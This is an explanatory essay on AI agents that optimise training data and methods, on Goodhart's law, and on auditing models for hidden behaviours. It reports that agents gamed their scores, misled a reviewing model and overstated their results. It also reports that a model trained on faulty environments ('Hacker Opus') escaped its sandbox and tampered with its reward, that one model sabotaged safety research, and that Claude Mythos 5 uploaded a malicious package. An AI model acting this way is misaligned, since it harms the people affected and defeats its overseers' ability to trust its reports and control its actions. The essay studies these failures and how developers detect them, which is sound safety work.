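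Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if the agents neglect any one benchmark. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of only 0.43, and a single share of zero makes the mean zero.

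According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with sycophancy at the low end. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns. The trained models did better in almost every case. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

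Using several benchmarks was important because methods developed on only one did little to improve results on others. When a team of agents worked on hidden instructions with a single benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second and closed only 2.0% on a third. Three larger teams each worked on jailbreaks with a single benchmark, and their best methods barely changed the average result on the benchmarks they had not used.

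Higher leaderboard scores also didn't always mean better behaviour in the Petri audits. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method in the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. That test showed no detectable benefit from moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top, although it covered only four methods.

The agents had to preserve general ability, but the check was loose. It rejected a method only if a model's score on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following fell by more than sampling error could explain, a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winners, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

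In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a combined measure of improvement. Another version scored higher, at 48.0, but the researchers' checks rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions that failed the checks, 69 failed for this reason.

### What the agents changed

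The agents' data often relied on contrast, as the German backdoor did. Of the 1,601 methods, 55% used matched examples that differed only in the feature the model should respond to. The winning method for deception, for instance, used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one. Without the true versions, it might have learned to contradict every statement. Most methods also took their target answers from the model they were training, so the model was learning when to give answers it could already produce.

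Larger datasets did not generally produce better scores. For most behaviours, the best methods used no more data than the worst. The typical method used about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for hallucination.

Data wasn't always the most useful thing to change, either. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy with restrictions, and measured the largest share of the gap that each search closed:

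| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public data only, ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus a term in the loss that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Data and training method without these restrictions | 26.4% |

The search with free choice of data tried more methods than any other and still came last. The extra loss term made much more difference. It trains the model to match the frozen copy's full set of probabilities for each next word, which carries more information than a single written answer. Each row comes from one search on one small model, so the difference between the first two rows may be chance. Still, for some targets, a searcher who controls only the data may have a much smaller reachable set than one who can also choose the loss.

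### An unfair race with human researchers

For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven behaviours, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, and they took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. The agents' lead looks especially large in Anthropic's figures for deception, at 85% of the gap against 20% for the humans, but the agents' figure averages the best results of several searches and the human figure averages six people's proposals. Anthropic says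 that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Like the agents' winning method, that proposal centered on training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agents may therefore owe much of their lead to repeated testing. Chen and colleagues also started 30 searches from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 in which agents chose their own starting points. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its researchers $150 an hour, so even an approach that relies on many attempts can be cheap.

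### About 2,400 examples for Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues then tried the method on a leading model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. To keep each attempt cheap, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It had to improve all ten behaviours together, as measured by Petri, without making any significantly worse.

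In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets. Training on the best one, about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Published recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more at the corresponding stage.

This is the strongest evidence that an agent can steer a large model by choosing data alone. It doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training, which has to address many problems besides these ten. The search optimised for scores on the same kind of audit that produced both figures. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment data, so the examples may mostly have made existing good behaviour more consistent, which would help explain why so few were enough. Ordinary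 fine-tuning on chosen data reduced sycophancy far less in the small Qwen model, but the two experiments used different scores, so their percentages aren't comparable.

An agent can also search for harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues report that an agent told to find data that would misalign a small model succeeded after many attempts.

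### Learning from a weaker teacher

Four months before Chen and colleagues' study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a different problem. A weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers wanted the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

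(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

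Several of the agents' methods selected or reordered data. One kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representations, and recovered 0.75 of the gap. Another trained first on the labels the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them, and recovered 0.68. The agents also adjusted labels and loss functions and combined many trained models, so the 0.97 doesn't measure the effect of data choice alone.

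The agents could request scores as often as they liked, which probably made the final figure somewhat too high. On other tasks, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but the second-best made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring answers, so a better version might work. But the agents had clearly exploited features of the small models and datasets they were given.

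### Cheating for a better score

Wen and colleagues also caught agents cheating. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Others worked out test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to check whether the code worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

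The rules in Chen and colleagues' experiment were stricter, and a monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In 8, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. None of these attempts became a winning method, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The count covers only cheating the monitor could detect, and these agents often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning.

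Repeating an identical recipe is a blind sweep over random noise, which raises the best recorded score without improving the recipe. When an outer loop keeps the top score, someone has to test the winner again to find out whether the recipe is better or the run was lucky.

### Trial and error, or foresight?

These experiments show that agents can often reach a measured target when they can try many recipes and see the results. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report a search that picked methods at random with the same number of training runs, so it's unclear how much of that success a blind sweep would have matched.

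Rising curves on a leaderboard don't show that an agent beats a blind sweep, because a blind sweep also produces them. In Chen and colleagues' searches, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. If the scores of 150 blind tries followed a bell curve centered on zero, the best score in the first quarter would also average about 80% of the best overall.

Other evidence suggests that the agents learned from their results. Later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, whereas methods tried blindly would not improve over time. For two of the behaviours, agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to learning from preferred and rejected answers once that began to score better. On sycophancy, agents that could read each other's results closed 23.3% of the gap after 150 methods, compared with 17.1% for agents that could not, although each setup was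 run only once.

Agents also start with knowledge that a blind sweep lacks. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used a version of one published technique. A random program would rarely train a model at all, so a fair baseline should draw at random from a list of sensible methods and datasets. It might do quite well. Chen and colleagues found that searches covering a wider range of ideas did no better than narrower ones, but Wen and colleagues found that agents made much more progress when each started in a different direction.

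There is less evidence that agents can pick a good recipe without trials. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and this worked much worse than letting agents develop ideas as results came in. Many ideas that sounded sensible failed. The researchers also preferred agents to an evolutionary search that altered ideas according to their scores alone, since an agent can read the training logs, notice that a promising method failed because of a bad setting, and fix it. These observations come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

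Language models can predict some of the effects of training on a dataset. In Ye and colleagues' test, a leading model predicted a dataset's side effects much better than human researchers did. But recognising the effect of a finished dataset is easier than designing one from scratch.

Agents still fail at harder research problems, even when they can run experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published. The agents had no internet access. The first two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% ignoring how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly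 identical experiments until they got better numbers by chance, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also failed to match it.

That test involved inventing a training method rather than choosing data, so it doesn't contradict the success with 2,400 examples. But it suggests that agents do better when published techniques already point toward a solution and the remaining work is mostly adjustment.

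The number of attempts also depends on how much time and compute each one takes. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods for each behaviour because one attempt took half an hour on one GPU. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and a full pretraining run takes weeks or months. A searcher limited to a few such attempts has to predict results from smaller models or from an understanding of how training works, and agents have shown much less skill at such prediction than at repeated trials.

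## Does the power to steer training mean that a score-seeking searcher will reach strange models?

In many of the experiments so far, researchers asked for something odd. Thrush and colleagues wanted a QR code in a model's weights, and Engstrom and colleagues wanted the worst image classifier they could get. A developer normally wants a good model and keeps whichever one scores best. For that kind of search to end in a strange model, four things have to be true:

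1. Some recipe open to the searcher produces strange models.
2. The searcher can find such a recipe before the budget runs out.
3. The score ranks a strange model above the ordinary ones.
4. The checks that follow don't remove it.

The work on poisoned examples, number lists and metagradients supports the first two fairly well, at least for simple behaviours. It is much weaker evidence about the score and the checks, because a searcher rewarded for a QR code has a score designed to favour the QR code. If a score meant to measure quality never favours strange models, or if the checks always catch them, a searcher could have great power over training and still end up with an ordinary model.

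### When the best score stops picking the best model

A score is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a stand-in tends to become less reliable once people select or act on it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this happens. The simplest starts from

score = quality + error

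Choosing the method with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for a large lucky error, so the winner is usually worse than its score would indicate. Chen and colleagues' agents tried to exploit this error by resubmitting unchanged methods for another chance at a higher score.

A score can also track quality well among ordinary models and fail among unusual ones. A simple formula may fit the observed cases because the terms it leaves out are small there, but selecting hard for a high score favors cases where those terms are large. This is close to edge instantiation. Other failures happen when someone acts on the measure itself, like a teacher who changes students' grades. Incentives can cause this too, as when British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer who rewards an AI agent for its leaderboard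 rank takes a similar risk.

In a small example, the scores of ordinary models follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Half the variance comes from real differences in quality and half from errors in the score. But one recipe in 1,000 produces a model that has learned to fool the grader, which scores 100 but has a true quality of 0. If the searcher tries n recipes at random, the chance of finding at least one such model is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

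| Recipes tried | Chance that the winner fools the grader | Average score of the best ordinary model | That model's true quality | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 65 | 58 | 57 |
| 100 | 10% | 75 | 63 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 82 | 66 | 24 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 89 | 69 | 0 |

In this blind sweep, the winner's average quality peaks at about 58, after roughly 35 recipes. Searching further raises the winning score but lowers the winner's average quality. An informed search could reach the bad recipe much sooner if partial versions of the trick also raise the score, because it could follow the rising score toward that recipe.

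Without the one bad recipe in 1,000, quality would keep rising with more searching, though only half as fast as the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the tail is long, optimising the score can become useless for the real goal or even harmful to it. Large, rare errors are also hard to notice in advance. A developer who tested this example's grader on 100 random models would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

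### A model trained where cheating pays

Real graders make such errors. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks such as programming problems, and often use a program to grade the results. Each task comes with an environment, the simulated workspace in which the model acts. In a faulty environment, the task may be impossible, or a trick may earn full marks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 existing, faulty environments. In each one, either models had cheated during real training runs or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers, Qi and colleagues, called the model Hacker Opus.

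The team tested Hacker Opus in simulations based partly on real security incidents. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attack other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the security simulations, it behaved worse than both the same model before this training and the publicly available Claude models.

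Outside graded tasks, however, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than ordinary Opus. Astral Codex Ten reports that it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it in a prompt that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for this kind of behaviour, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

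So the bad choice of data affected the model far beyond the 80 environments, but mostly where it thought someone was grading it. Training on insecure code, by contrast, changed GPT-4o's answers to many kinds of ordinary questions. The blog's tentative explanation is that Hacker Opus had an innocent reason for cheating, which was to pass its training, much like the models that wrote insecure code because a user needed it for a class.

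Learned cheating sometimes spreads further. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model went on to consider harmful goals, and when researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it tried to sabotage the work. Inoculation prompts greatly reduced these effects, while prompts that forbade cheating made them worse. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned in programming. Ordinary alignment training may therefore help confine the damage, though neither study establishes this.

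Other evidence suggests that the spread is a matter of degree. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 12 combinations of models and harmful datasets. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. Hacker Opus would fit their account if prompts with a visible grader lie close to its training data whatever their subject, but nobody seems to have measured that.

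Hacker Opus is good evidence that a score can favour a strange model. Those 80 environments rewarded cheating, although nobody designed them to. An outer loop that scored models on tasks with similar faults would probably rank Hacker Opus highly, and checking it in ordinary conversations would reveal little wrong. The main limitation is that the researchers deliberately collected faulty environments, which in normal training are mixed with sound ones.

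### How a held-out test becomes part of the score

A held-out test gives a fair estimate only if its results don't influence which model is chosen. Suppose that 100 models would each get 70% of questions right in the long run, and each takes the same test of 1,000 questions. Chance moves each score by about 1.4 points. If the models' mistakes are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 73.6%, even if nobody has cheated or seen the questions. On fresh questions, it will fall back to 70%.

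A pass-or-fail check wears out in the same way. Suppose a check catches 90% of strange models, and a searcher whose model fails simply tries another recipe. By the time the searcher has submitted 22 strange models, the chance that at least one has passed is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

The calculation assumes that each strange model has an independent chance of passing the check. If the check instead reliably catches some kinds of strange model and misses others, the search will end up finding the kinds that the check misses.

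Chen and colleagues accounted for this problem. They used their hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further, so they treated it as a validation set and used Petri audits, which had not influenced that choice, as the real test. Petri could not serve as an independent test in the search for data to train Claude Opus 4.8, because that search used Petri for its score.

A check can also enter the inner loop by accident. Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of cheating. They try not to reward or penalise that reasoning in training, since this could teach the model to hide its real reasons. Anthropic found that configuration mistakes had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so anyway. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share of faulty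 environments at 8% and argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have exposed the problem. If each sample had an 8% chance of showing the fault, the chance that none of the 100 would show it is about 1 in 4,000. Developers can therefore prevent some failures of this kind with little effort by inspecting samples.

### Auditing the data and the trained model

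Anthropic has tried to audit training data on a large scale. In April 2026, it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in its production mix for faults ranging from cheating to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that other faulty environments had gone undetected. Anthropic gives no overall detection rate. The best rate for data so far is 86%, which a language model achieved in Ye and colleagues' test of predicting side effects. Even a careful review of each dataset separately could miss a combination like the German number lists, in which clean data strengthened the poison.

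An auditor can examine the finished model instead. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

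The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as chat. Tools for inspecting the network's internals helped less, and some distracted the agent with false leads.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe their own hidden behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, then trained one small set of added weights that makes every copy state its behaviour. An auditor can attach these weights to a new model built from the same original.

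| Models audited | Auditor's tools | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | Chat only | 35.5% |
| All 56 | Chat and the best *AuditBench* tool | 58.0% |
| All 56 | Chat and an introspection adapter | 59% |
| Trained on documents about the behaviour, weaker concealment training | Average over all tools | 51.3% |
| Trained on examples of the behaviour, stronger concealment training | Average over all tools | 22.2% |

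Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but if the other figure of 58.0% is right, the adapter's lead could be as small as one point. The adapter gave at least one correct answer for 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor still has to recognise which answers are true. For two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of the adapter's answers mentioned behaviour of this kind, compared with 15.8% for comparable models without it. A single such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

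The adapter was also less effective at revealing the motive behind a group of behaviours. One model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model. It admitted to 16 of these with the adapter and 2 without, but it never said that it was aiming for the reward model's approval. Human investigators did better on the original version of this model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which teams of researchers searched for the model's hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it.

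These rates could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a model from an ordinary search. The auditing agent was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model would probably do better. Before the concealment training, the test models often disclosed their planted behaviour when asked, and a developer who only wants a high score has no reason to add such training. On the other hand, the agent had been told there was one planted behaviour to find, and narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a long training run. A searcher who keeps only models that pass an audit may also unintentionally select for concealment.

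Audits of real products have missed serious problems. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and the model ignored strong evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

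### Retraining without the suspect data

A developer who catches a problem can remove its cause and train again. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The developers went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model did these things before and after the change, so it's hard to say how completely this worked.

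Retraining depends on having a suspected cause. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning, but found no single cause. The behaviour appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more environments designed for alignment training reduced it. A developer may therefore be able to train against a behaviour without knowing which data produced it, but then has to trust the test that measures the improvement.

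### The sceptic's best reply

A sceptic can accept all of this and still point out that searchers that seek only a good score mostly find ordinary data. Chen and colleagues let their agents choose almost any method, and the agents kept returning to standard ones. On power seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model on preferred and rejected answers. The agents' attempts to cheat hardly ever worked. Methods that exploit one benchmark also tend to fail on others, so a developer who tests for transfer will usually discard them.

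Results from the newest models also give the sceptic some support. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, on a cheating benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. If heavy optimisation always led to models that exploit their scores, these models should be among the worst.

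This is persuasive about the searches researchers have run so far, but those searches were short and closely supervised. Chen and colleagues' agents made about 150 attempts at each behaviour. If one recipe in 1,000 is bad, as in the example, 150 random attempts would find it only 14% of the time. The agents also started from a survey of published methods, which kept them close to known methods.

When Chen and colleagues made two further agents accept only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods did as well as before or better on the scored benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Unusual methods can therefore score well, and some are real improvements. Agents may have found few of them mainly because they didn't look for them.

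Failure to transfer also offers only limited reassurance. People who worry about extreme solutions expect a model to score well and then behave badly elsewhere. Poor transfer protects a developer only if someone tests the right situations before relying on the model, and Anthropic's audits hadn't covered the situation in which Mythos 5 went wrong. Hacker Opus's cheating did transfer, from faulty training tasks to simulated attacks on other systems.

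If developers keep choosing models by a transfer test, that test becomes part of the score too. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that optimising AI-generated research for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so those that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose that 100 candidate models have serious flaws and a check exposes 90 of them. Discarding those 90 helps, but the other 10 have flaws the check can't detect, so running it again won't expose them.

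Gray Swan's results also vary widely between developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same benchmark. All of these models were trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent can't be what keeps the rate low. Anthropic believes that its work on finding and repairing faulty environments is a major reason its released models are unlikely to seek reward in more dangerous ways. If that is right, a score-seeking search need not produce a strange model, but avoiding one requires continual repair of the score and some checks that the search can't use.
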